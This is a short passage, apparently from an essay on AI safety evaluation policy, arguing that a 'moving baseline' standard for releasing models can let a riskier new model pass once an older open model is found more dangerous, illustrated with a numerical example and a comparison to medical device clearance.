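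Under a moving baseline, the discovery that an earlier model is more dangerous than believed can make it easier for a later model to pass. With medical devices, by contrast, when one turns out to be dangerous, doctors have reason to suspect the devices cleared by comparison with it. Suppose testers discover that an existing open model gives attackers a 7.0% chance of success, when everyone had put it at 5.0%. A new model at 7.5% would have failed a 1-percentage-point margin before the discovery but passes after it, and an auditor who checked the subtraction would find it correct.
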